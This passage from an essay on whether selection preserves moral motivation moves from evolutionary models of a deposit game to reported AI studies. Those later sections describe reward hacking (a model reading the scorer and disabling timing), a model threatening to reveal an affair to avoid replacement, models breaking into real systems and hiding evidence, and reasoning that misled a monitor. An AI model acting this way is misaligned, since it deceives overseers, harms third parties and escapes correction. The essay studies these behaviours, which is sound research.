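| **Skilled pretence wins** | Conduct improves, but only as long as the monitoring lasts | Conduct stays good in public and gets worse in private |

More monitoring doesn't always strengthen selection for a conscience, however. In the deposit game, an agent who can tell when others will know what he did gains 2(1 − *q*) over one who always helps, so his advantage disappears as *q* approaches 1. Under complete monitoring both kinds of agent would act alike, so selection would neither reward pretence nor penalise the lack of a conscience. Over many generations of perfect inspection, trustees' moral motivation could fade by chance, and nobody would notice until the inspection ended.

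The table's other column may matter more for artificial agents, since some AI systems already behave differently when they recognise a test.

Watching people is a poor way to tell who is only pretending to be moral. *Cooperating to show that you care* explains that a signal is honest only if sending it is worthwhile for people who have the quality it advertises and not for those who lack it. Returning a deposit in front of witnesses is worthwhile for both a sincere trustee and a pretender, so the witnesses learn little about what either would do alone. A good deed discovered by accident is better evidence. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people cooperated more with someone who had helped a third party while believing that nobody could repay him. This response gives real concern an extra reward, although a clever pretender would arrange for his good deeds to be discovered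 as if by accident.

Self-deception makes the test harder, because the self-deceiver feels sincere. He might differ from a person with real concern mainly in his use of excuses. Kant's trustee, for example, could tell himself that the heirs would only waste the money. We would expect a self-deceiver to keep an untraceable deposit when he has such an excuse and otherwise return it. The coin in Batson's study may have given participants an excuse of this kind, since they could say that they had used a fair procedure.

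### What a pretender has to know

A pretender who wants a good reputation has to know before he acts what other people will condemn. Often this takes more than a list of rules. Under Nowak and Sigmund's original scoring, for example, a trustee who refuses to help a known cheat damages his own record, although the refusal seems fair. Their 2005 review describes an analysis of 4,096 strategies by Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa, who found that only eight were both cooperative and stable. All eight distinguish justified from unjustified refusals. Someone who lives among people with such standards must understand when a refusal is justified, whether or not he cares. After justifiably refusing to give to a miser, players in laboratory games tend to be more generous in the next round, as if they expected others to misunderstand the refusal.

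Selection for a good reputation can preserve moral understanding while weakening moral motivation. Someone who stops caring about morality can keep their reputation as long as they can still tell what to do in public, but without that understanding they will soon make mistakes that others notice.

But a pretender learns what other people condemn, and those people may be wrong. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* models people who contribute to a shared project because doing so wins them trust later. The conditions for this to last don't depend on how much good the project does, so people would contribute even if it did none, as with some displays of loyalty. A pretender in such a society would learn to make useless displays as carefully as he learned to return deposits.

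Self-deception can damage moral knowledge. Someone who keeps an untraceable deposit while consciously pretending to be honest knows that it belongs to the heirs, but a self-deceiver has persuaded himself that it doesn't, or that his case is special. He needs to be wrong only where his own interests are at stake, though, so he could still give other trustees correct advice.

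## How costly moral motives can persist when no one is watching

A trustee who returns an untraceable deposit gains no trust or reputation. He loses 2 units, and the owner gains 4 without knowing who returned it. Selection will remove the motive to return such deposits unless the gains from honesty go mainly to other honest agents, trustees who keep deposits also suffer losses, or a loss of 2 is too small for selection to act on.

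### What if everyone did as I do?

Honest agents can benefit one another without recognising anybody if they meet each other more often than they would by chance, which theorists call assortment. Suppose each agent meets someone of his own type with probability *s*, and otherwise meets a random member of the town. If a fraction *f* of the town returns deposits, a returner averages 4*s* + 4(1 − *s*)*f* and a keeper averages 2 + 4(1 − *s*)*f*. Returners do better if *s* is above 0.5, however few of them there are. At *s* = 0, keepers are 2 ahead, as before.

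Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which motives selection would favour in such a population if nobody could see anyone else's. They allowed for almost any motive, including altruism and spite. The agent that does best cares partly about his actual payoff and partly about what he would get if the other person acted as he does. If π(*x*, *y*) is the payoff of someone who does *x* when the other does *y*, this agent maximises

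(1 − *k*)π(*x*, *y*) + *k*π(*x*, *x*),

where *k* is his "degree of morality". At *k* = 0 he is simply selfish. At *k* = 1 he considers only what would happen if everyone did the same, which resembles Kant's test for a moral principle.

In the deposit game, if he expects the other person to return his property, returning the deposit gives him 4, both in fact and if both people did the same. Keeping it gives him 6 in fact but only 2 if both people kept, so he values keeping at 6 − 4*k*. He therefore returns the deposit if *k* is above 0.5. If he expects the other person to keep, he values returning at 4*k* and keeping at 2, so the threshold is the same.

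Alger and Weibull proved that the stable value of *k* is *s*, the degree of assortment. Suppose everyone has this degree of morality and does *x*, except for a few newcomers who do *y*. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability *s* and a resident otherwise, so his average payoff is (1 − *s*)π(*y*, *x*) + *s*π(*y*, *y*). The residents chose *x* because it maximises this same quantity, so *y* can't earn more. They don't need to think about newcomers or selection. They can sincerely ask what would happen if everyone kept deposits, and act on the answer when they are alone.

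This is the best case in evolutionary theory for a motive that looks like moral concern and doesn't depend on an audience. It assumes that a very large population meets in pairs, that nobody can influence the matching, and that people respond sensibly to how common each type is. Alger and Weibull (2016) later extended the result to groups of any finite size. If meetings are purely random, the stable *k* is 0, which leaves only self-interest.

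The model also assumes that people are equally likely to find themselves on either side. Suppose chance decides which of two people has a wealth of 9 and which has 3, and that well-being is the logarithm of wealth. The richer person gives nothing unless *k* is above 1/3. At *k* = 0.5 he gives 1, and at *k* = 1 he gives 3, which leaves them equal. He gives because he might have been the poorer one. This reasoning does not protect the chickens that people kill for food, since chickens never have to decide how to treat people. It protects heirs only if trustees are sometimes heirs to deposits that others hold.

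The motive also does not always lead to kind behaviour. In an example that Alger and Weibull credit to Ariel Rubinstein, two people each choose one of two actions. If they choose differently, the one who chose the first action gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they choose the same action, both get nothing. In a country where everyone chooses the first action, a selfish visitor chooses the second, so he gets 1 and his host gets 2. A visitor with *k* = 1 tosses a coin, because that would be the best rule if everyone followed it. On average he gets 0.5 and his host gets 1.

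### Objections to the result

In *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020) give a counterexample to the theorem, though they think the problem is fairly easy to repair. Their more serious objection is that ordinary altruists, who give weight *s* to what the other person actually receives, can sometimes displace *Homo moralis* if agents can randomise or can agree that one of them will do more than the other. The sequel, *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (Akdeniz et al., 2023), considers two ways of revising the model. Under one, the moral agents behave differently from altruists and lose to them. Under the other, the moral agents do not lose, but any equilibrium among them is also an equilibrium among altruists.

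*Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) gives an example that favours the moral agents. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. Altruists can get stuck in an equilibrium where each goes for the stag only some of the time, and newcomers who always go for the stag then do better. These findings are compatible, because altruists may have all the equilibria that the revised moral agents have, plus some weaker ones.

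In the deposit game, the dispute makes no difference to behavior. An altruist loses 2 by returning a deposit and values the owner's gain at 4*s*, so he too returns it if *s* is above 0.5. Selection then can't distinguish a trustee who cares about the owner from one who cares about acting on a rule that everyone could follow.

Some evidence suggests that people have the second motive. Van Leeuwen and Alger, in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, had people play social dilemmas in a laboratory and estimated the motives behind their choices. Participants fell into two or three types, and every type showed some Kantian concern, combined with a dislike of being ahead of others, behind them, or both. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) objects that if the payoffs are money, *Homo moralis* cares only about outcomes, which leaves several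 experimental regularities unexplained.

The experiment doesn't show that assortment produced the motive, and Akdeniz and colleagues doubt that it did. Since human groups are structured much like those of other primates, assortment by descent can't easily explain why only humans became moral. People also extend moral concern to unrelated strangers, with whom *s* should be 0. And the model assumes that motives are hidden, but humans are unusually good at working out what others want. These facts fit better with the theory that a conscience benefits its owner because others can detect it.

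Assortment may also change. Newton (2014), in *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity*, concluded that Alger and Weibull's main result fails when selection also acts on the matching process. Behaviour is then unstable if it is inefficient or if someone could gain by departing from it. In the deposit game, mutual keeping is inefficient, and either side could gain by departing from mutual returning, so neither would last under these conditions.

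### Relatives, copies and one's own type

Families are the clearest source of assortment. Suppose a rare value appears in one parent, and each child takes each of its values from one parent or the other at random. If one child has the rare value, a full sibling has it with probability 1/2 and a half-sibling with probability 1/4. These probabilities are the same whether children inherit the value through genes or learn it at home.

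Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule. Selection favours helping a relative if *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the relative, *c* is the cost to the helper, and *r* is how closely they are related. In the deposit game *b* is 4 and *c* is 2, so *r* must be above 1/2. Full siblings have an *r* of exactly 1/2 and half-siblings have less, so neither meets the condition. If each deposit were worth 5 to its owner, selection would favour returning it to a full sibling.

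Observations of animals support the rule and show one way it can fail. Akdeniz and colleagues report that male chimpanzees cooperate more with brothers who share their mother than with unrelated males, but don't favor brothers who share only their father. This is probably because they can't tell who those brothers are.

Kinship also stops favouring help if relatives compete mainly with each other. Suppose honest trustees live together in one village, where each earns 4, and keepers live in another, where each earns 2. If each village has a fixed number of places for apprentices, the trustees train no more apprentices than the keepers, because they are bidding against equally rich neighbours. Honesty spreads only if the two villages compete for the same places. In general, selection favours help only if agents cooperate with their own type more than they compete with it.

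Alger and Weibull derive the result that people treat outsiders worse under this mechanism. In their example, a business school teacher changes how he teaches ethics, and 40 of the 100 students in his class adopt the new values. If graduates choose a classmate as a business partner half the time, the degree of assortment is about 0.2. But if they can tell who their classmates are, the stable degree of morality rises to 39/99, or about 0.39, towards classmates and falls to 0 towards everyone else, because nobody outside the class holds the new values. Alger and Weibull expect the same to hold for language, religion, nationality and ethnicity.

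Agents that can be copied exactly could reach much higher degrees of assortment than siblings, but whether copying protects honesty depends on how the copies are updated. Suppose a firm runs 100 copies of an honest trustee program that deal only with each other. If the firm alters one copy so that it keeps deposits, that copy meets only honest ones and gets 6 every time. In Alger and Weibull's formula, if *n* copies deal only with each other and each change affects *m* of them on average, the degree of assortment is (*m* − 1)/(*n* − 1). With 100 copies, that is 0 if the firm changes one copy at a time, about 0.6 if it changes 60, and 1 if it always updates the whole batch.

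Even then, only the copies benefit. If one copy holds clients' deposits and another audits the accounts, selection for mutual help would favour an auditor that ignores the other copy's thefts. The clients would be better off with an auditor of a different type.

Partner choice gives a similar result without families or copies. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023), agents can leave their partners for better ones. One type first wants each pair to do as well as possible, then wants as much as it can get for itself. It prospers when motives are visible, but when they are hidden, it may stay in a bad partnership for fear that a promising stranger is an impostor.

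Wang and Wu's other type gets satisfaction only from dealing with its own kind, and wants such pairs to do as well as possible. An impostor can't take anything this type cares about, so the type has no reason to stay in a bad match. Agents of this type end up matched with each other and earn at least as much as any rival, whatever their share of the population. A trustee of this type would return deposits to his own kind and be indifferent to what anyone else lost.

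### Who pays to punish

Punishment makes keeping deposits less profitable, but someone has to catch the keeper and bear the cost of punishing him. If nobody can trace a deposit, punishment is useless. If inspectors catch one keeper in four, a fine of more than 8 is enough to deter selfish trustees, as an earlier calculation showed.

Suppose the inspectors cost each trustee 1 per deposit. Everyone then gets 3, compared with 2 if everyone keeps the deposits. A trustee who doesn't pay gets 4, but if nobody pays, inspections stop and trustees start keeping deposits again. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. A town can often solve it, because it is much easier to see who hasn't paid a levy than who has kept a secret deposit. Institutions work partly by replacing an offence that is hard to detect with one that is easy to detect.

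The inspectors can still be bribed. A keeper who faces a fine of 9 would pay an inspector 5 to ignore it, and both would be better off. The town can hire someone to watch the inspectors, but unless everyone in the chain answers to someone else with a reason to check, it will need some people who are honest when no one is watching.

People do punish at their own expense. In an experiment published in 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let students contribute to a common project and then pay to reduce the earnings of anyone in their group. Each unit spent cost the target three. Many students punished low contributors they would never meet again. Contributions rose over time when punishment was possible and fell when it wasn't. But the students could see what each member had contributed, so the experiment provides little evidence about offences that nobody sees.

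*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* develops one explanation, that vengefulness deters people who can foresee it. Robert Boyd and colleagues proposed another in 2003. Honesty costs a trustee 2 per deposit however honest his neighbours are, but the cost of punishing depends on how many keepers there are. If a punisher spends 1 on each keeper, he spends 50 a year in a town with 50 keepers and 1 in a town with one. So once keepers are rare, punishers are barely worse off than others, and mild competition between groups may be enough to sustain them.

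Punishment preserves honest conduct better than honest motives. Alger and Weibull note that a fee for doing wrong would change what *Homo moralis* does, but selection would leave his degree of morality unchanged as long as the pattern of who meets whom stayed the same. However, their theorem applies only when moral agents compete with types that behave differently. If a fine makes everyone return deposits, conscience can become less common by chance, just as it can under perfect inspection.

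Fines can also enforce any rule, including unjust ones. If a town fined people for returning deposits to a despised family, they would obey for the same reason, to avoid the fine. And rules that townspeople make for their own benefit may again leave out people who cannot vote, such as foreigners.

### Competition between groups

A trustee who returns deposits earns less than those in his town who keep them, but a town of honest trustees is richer than a town of dishonest ones. If richer towns grow faster or attract imitators, honesty might spread even though honest trustees earn less within each town. The table below assumes two towns of equal size, in which people meet at random within their own town.

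| Returners in each town | Returners' average payoff | Keepers' average payoff | Variation that lies between towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 3.28 | 2.72 | 64% |
| 70% and 30% | 2.32 | 3.68 | 16% |

In both rows, keepers are 2 ahead in each town. Returners still do better overall in the first row, because most of them live among other returners. In the deposit game, they do better if more than half of the variance lies between towns. More generally, that share has to exceed *c*/*b*, the cost of helping divided by the benefit. This is Hamilton's rule again, because returners and keepers tend to live in different towns, which is a form of assortment. If help costs 1 and gives 20, the share only has to exceed 5%.

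The advantage doesn't last on its own. After one generation, the share of returners in the first town falls from 90% to 85%. If the towns never mix or divide, keepers will eventually take over both. Something has to keep the towns different, such as newcomers adopting local customs or honest towns founding new ones. The towns also have to compete with each other, for the same reason as the two villages.

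The evidence suggests that culture is a more promising route than genes. Akdeniz and colleagues cite Bell, Richerson and McElreath, who found that human groups differ more in their culture than in their genes. But the cultural differences still have to exceed *c*/*b*, and for an exchange as modest as the deposit game they would have to be very large.

Competition between groups protects outsiders least. When a trustee refuses to return a foreigner's deposit, his town gains 2 and a rival town loses 4. A town whose trustees are scrupulous at home and rob foreigners will do better than one whose trustees are honest with everyone. In 2007, Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles published simulations in which neither altruism towards one's own group nor hostility towards others succeeded alone, but the two could evolve together because the combination led groups into wars that altruists helped to win.

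Selection for the good of the group may not favour fairness over loyalty, even within the group. *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* (Avataneo, Norman and Persico, 2025) models care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity as changes to what players want in simple games, mostly assuming that players can see each other's principles. A planner who wanted the smallest stable code that made everyone as well off as possible would need only one principle, either fairness or loyalty. Avataneo and colleagues also found that a moral principle that entirely overrides self-interest can sometimes be stable, but never in a game where it makes the population better off than self-interest would.

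### Room for costly traits

A motive can also survive because it puts its holder at only a small disadvantage. Suppose a trustee earns 1,000 over his career and meets just one untraceable deposit, which he returns at a cost of 2. He earns 0.2% less than one who would keep it. In a town of 100 trustees, chance has more effect than that difference on which motive spreads. If half the trustees start out honest, honesty has nearly an even chance of spreading to all of them.

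In a population of a million, chance mostly averages out, and the ratio of honest trustees to keepers halves about every 350 generations. For humans that is roughly 9,000 years, during which many other things could change. For programs whose designers replaced them every week, it would be less than seven years.

Competition can also be weak because an agent has no close rivals. A trustee with the only safe in town can return every deposit and still train as many apprentices as he likes. Alger mentions a model where relatives produce and share food, and the stable degree of altruism is lower in harsh environments than in generous ones. But in that model, relatives can see how altruistic the others are.

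The best evidence from markets may come from American laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found in 2003 that firms protected by these laws paid their workers more, but also built fewer new plants, closed fewer old ones and became less productive. They interpreted this as managers preferring a quiet life. So agents do use freedom from competition to pursue things they care about, but those things may not be moral.

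Slack is the only one of these mechanisms that doesn't favour an agent's own relatives, copies, partners or group. It lets a rich trustee go on caring about heirs he will never meet, or go on wanting to do whatever turns out to be right. But slack can't produce such a motive or restore it once it is gone, and it just as easily lets a trustee who enjoys tormenting his apprentices continue. Slack also ends when a serious rival appears, unless agents find some way to stop competing altogether.

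## Tests of AI systems that know the right answer

Competition leaves AI systems very little room for behavior that lowers their performance. Developers train a language model, a program that learns to continue text, partly by giving it tasks and reinforcing whatever led to high scores, and then release the versions that do best. This is selection in the ordinary sense, because attempts vary, some score higher, and training retains what the successful ones had in common. Researchers can also ask a model what it ought to do and then give it a chance to do something else, so these systems are the closest thing to the town of trustees that anyone can experiment on.

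### What the tests measure

In these tests, a model's "knowledge" is the answer it gives when asked, and its "motivation" is what it does when it has a task to finish. For example, researchers could ask a model whether a trustee may keep an untraceable deposit, then put the model in charge of one.

Showing that either measure captures what it is named for would take an argument. Models learn from text by people who make moral judgments, so a model might say "that would be wrong" to report what people generally think, as Hare's amoralist does. Conduct is ambiguous too. A machine that keeps the deposit may have little or no inclination to return it, but it may also have misread the situation or be continuing a story in which the machine is the villain. A strong internalist will also say that a machine that does lack the inclination has not made the moral judgment.

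Researchers can run a model from the same point hundreds of times and change a single sentence of its input, which they can't do with professors or with patients such as EVR.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, used the weakest measure of action, a choice between two written descriptions. They tested seven models on 56 values, such as equality, honesty and social power, in 132 settings that combined 12 countries with 11 topics. Each model rated how far it agreed with a value and separately chose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match between ratings and choices, GPT-4o-mini scored highest at 0.56, while GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model by then, scored 0.18. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.51 in American settings and 0.30 in Ugandan ones.

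These scores make the gap look bigger than it is. GPT-4o-mini's choice contradicted its rating in 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or about 15%. Its score seems so low because the formula gives no credit when a model endorses a value and then chooses an action that fits it, which is what usually happened. The "actions" were also written answers, and Shen and colleagues say that they use the terms "value" and "action" only for measurement. A trustee who endorses honesty on a questionnaire and then answers that he would keep a deposit is inconsistent, but he hasn't yet taken anything from the heirs.

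### Cheating on a task

The gap between knowing and doing is harder to dismiss when a model does real work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how OpenAI's model o3 behaved on METR's programming tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation, and a scorer would time the program and compare its result with the correct answer. Instead of doing the calculation, o3's program searched the running scorer for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the mechanism used for timing. Researchers call this reward hacking.

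METR then asked o3 whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its shortcuts were what the user intended, so some of its cheating may have come from misunderstanding.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set, where o3 could read the scoring code. METR also ran one task 20 times with each of several added instructions. Telling o3 to solve the problem in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt said that the work would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

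o3 might have treated these tasks as games in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge, and METR suspects that the high stakes looked contrived. Against this, METR paid people for high scores on its tasks and knows of only one who cheated in this way, though people had easier methods, such as starting the clock late.

Selection offers a fairly simple explanation. An exploit that nobody notices scores at least as well as an honest solution, so reinforcement learning strengthens it too. Such training substantially increases how often models exploit badly specified goals. METR thinks its tasks are more like those that teach models to get high scores than those that teach them to follow instructions. An apprentice might turn out much the same if he was paid by the size of his balance for most of his training and heard only a few lectures on honesty.

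METR warns that penalising a model whenever a second model catches it cheating also rewards cheating too subtle to catch, and prefers to repair the scoring code. The town of trustees can likewise fine those who keep deposits, which favours trustees who hide them well, or make deposits traceable.

Some later models have hidden their shortcuts. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents working inside these companies could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate without any human knowing, and plausibly had a motive to. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports that one OpenAI model, instructed to use particular software, did the job another way and inserted code that erased the evidence. METR's researchers didn't think this was cause for alarm yet,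 but a model that hides evidence is responding to what the user would object to. A pretender needs that knowledge, and can have it without judging that cheating is wrong.

### Blackmail by a model that notes the problem

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 leading models from several developers in fictional companies. The models had harmless business goals, could send emails on their own and could read sensitive information. Models from every developer harmed the company in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment* reproduces the main findings.

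In *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison quotes the scenario that attracted the most attention. Claude Opus 4 had access to emails implying that engineers would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the engineer went ahead.

Anthropic ruled out confusion as the explanation for models' ethical violations in tests. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic reported that models showed "sophisticated awareness of ethical constraints" and violated them anyway when the stakes were high enough. The models also disobeyed direct instructions not to take those actions. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case outside a test.

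A model that writes that blackmail is wrong and then sends the threat closely resembles Patrick, who agrees that he is obligated to help but can't be bothered. Such a case goes beyond what the orthogonality thesis requires, since the model seems to have moral understanding as well as planning skill. Unlike Patrick, though, the model may have been playing a part. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction usually does. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

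If Kutasov and colleagues are right, the model may have been playing a character both when it remarked on ethics and when it made the threat, in which case the threat wouldn't show that the model itself lacks a conscience. But a model with a real email account does the same damage whether or not it is playing a character.

### Four break-ins and what the models took to be real

Sometimes the failure may lie in a model's beliefs instead of its motives. Between January and the summer of 2026, four Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks to a false belief, because the models kept writing that the internet they had found was simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and conceded that it had relied too heavily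 on what Claude said it believed.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, whose task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional company. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, and waited for its target to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to get into a real company's database. Early on, Mythos 5 had noted that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack on real people's software and would not be okay, but it then became fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

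The model's written moral judgment was correct, and the remaining question was whether the internet was real. Anthropic tested in several ways how the model had handled that question.

| What Anthropic did | Result |
|---|---|
| Showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own | They called 79% of the pieces signs of a real system |
| Read what Mythos 5 wrote about the same evidence during the incident | It called about 1% of it real |
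| Added stronger signs of reality just before it committed to the upload | It noted that the target might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but went on attacking about 45% of the time either way |
| Stated outright that the host was live on the public internet | It never used that route to upload the package, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated one |

Mythos 5 acted rightly when told outright that the situation was real, but explained away every lesser sign. An honestly mistaken agent should have become more careful as those signs mounted, and an agent that didn't care at all should have ignored the outright statement too. Suikkanen's type B minds would tend towards this fault if honesty put them at a disadvantage, because their moral judgments bring motives with them, and the easiest way to avoid the motive is not to make the judgment.

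When Anthropic interrupted the transcript to ask whether Mythos 5's actions might affect real systems, the model admitted that they might in 13% of cases, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When asked why it was continuing despite the possible risk, it backed away from the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when it came at the end of the transcript, but 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns after it.

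Trivers thought that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others, and something similar happened by accident here. Anthropic ran the transcript through a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. But Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and tools for examining the model's internal states gave only weak evidence that those states differed from what it wrote. Anthropic found biased reasoning in some training runs, but the bias didn't grow during training, so there is no good evidence that selection produced it.

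The other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed it had permission, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It went ahead far less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which is roughly how an agent with moral motivation but a mistaken belief would act. An internal research model stopped as soon as it concluded that it was on the real internet, but in most reruns it kept attacking.

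In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time, but only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

### Teaching a model to give moral advice

Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching a model to reason about right and wrong can improve its conduct, which wouldn't happen if knowledge and motivation were entirely separate in these systems. In their three fictional scenarios, where a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs.

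Training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as many examples.

They then tried very different examples, in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the model gives careful advice. For instance, the user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight. The model never had to act in these examples, but its own misbehaviour fell about as far as it had with the earlier examples, with one twenty-eighth as much training text.

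Ethics professors spend their careers on this sort of reasoning and seem to behave no better than their colleagues, so it is not obvious why training on advice would change a model's conduct. The examples may have taught the model a character, which then shaped its conduct. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the advice, then rewrote it with the relevant part of Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) in view. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than before training. So the model could already produce the good advice when it was shown the relevant text, and training seems to have changed what it did without that text. That is closer to adding a motive than to adding knowledge, although the same training might have done both.

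In another experiment, documents about the constitution combined with stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In further tests, the benefit of such documents survived later reinforcement learning, which might have removed it by selecting for high scores.

Training directly on the temptation scenarios improved results on them only modestly and, worse, did not improve results on separate audits of the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations very different from its training.

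Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic about alignment training in general. Lindsey, who studies what happens inside models at Anthropic, writes that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report better results. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

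The two findings are compatible, because Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks already measure. Nobody had a benchmark for the confusion of signals that Mythos 5 encountered, and Anthropic didn't find the problem in its tests before release.

Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence that o3 and the blackmailing models recognised a problem came from what they wrote. If a newer model does something wrong without writing about it, researchers will find it harder to tell whether the model missed the problem or noticed it and didn't mention it.

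### Selecting for sales, votes and attention

Unlike the studies above, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) selected for success against rivals and then checked what happened to honesty. El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write three kinds of message: sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, said which they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

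Another model, GPT-4o, checked for false claims by comparing the messages with the original descriptions. The results below are for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Messages | Model | Gain | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
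| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Nine of their ten average results got worse after training, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The most striking result is a 188.6% rise in disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen, alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement. Some of the other headline pairs are misleading. For example, the 4.9% gain in votes is Llama's, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation presented with it is Qwen's.

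The changes were small in absolute terms, and most messages stayed honest. The changes were also useful to the seller. In El and Zou's comparisons of paired sales pitches, people preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

The audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't check any claim or punish a false one later. The chance that others know an agent's record, which Nowak and Sigmund call *q*, was zero, so reputation could not reward honesty. That makes the experiment a fair model of an untraceable deposit but a poor one of a shop that relies on repeat customers. The Llama result for social media also shows that selection favoured whatever the audience liked, not falsehood as such, since the more popular posts in that case contained fewer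 false claims. El and Zou note that earlier studies have found that cooperation and social norms can develop when simulated agents meet repeatedly.

El and Zou measured the trained models' behavior but didn't ask them whether their claims were true. If the model that made up the silicone claim still answered, when asked, that the description doesn't mention silicone, then selection had weakened its honesty but not its knowledge. If it now insisted that the case was silicone, it would have lost the knowledge too, like the town's trustees who sincerely believe that unclaimed deposits are theirs. Researchers could test this by asking a model the same factual questions before and after training it to sell.

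## Arguments about which motives would survive long-run competition

El and Zou selected their models for sales during a single course of training. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that companies and countries will put AI agents under similar pressure for as long as they compete, and that this will mostly favour selfish agents. He calls an agent selfish if its behaviour spreads its own kind at the expense of others, whatever it intends. His example is a parasitic fluke that drives an ant up a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant and take in the fluke.

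### Why selection would act on AI agents

Hendrycks thinks AI agents will easily meet the conditions for selection. Companies will want agents for different jobs and will give them different goals and limits. Developers build new agents by altering old ones, and even an agent trained from scratch inherits the data and methods that worked before. Rivals copy whatever sells. Millions of AI generations could also fit into one human lifetime.

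Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent may seldom break the law, but it has every option the first has, plus a few profitable illegal ones. If both agents are trustees, they behave differently only when nobody can trace a deposit. Hendrycks concludes that agents with weaker constraints will generally outcompete others, even if some developers build scrupulous agents.

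The second agent faces the same limits as a trustee who is honest only when others will know. Hendrycks's conclusion is therefore most secure when agents rarely misjudge the risk of discovery and their victims cannot choose which agent they deal with.

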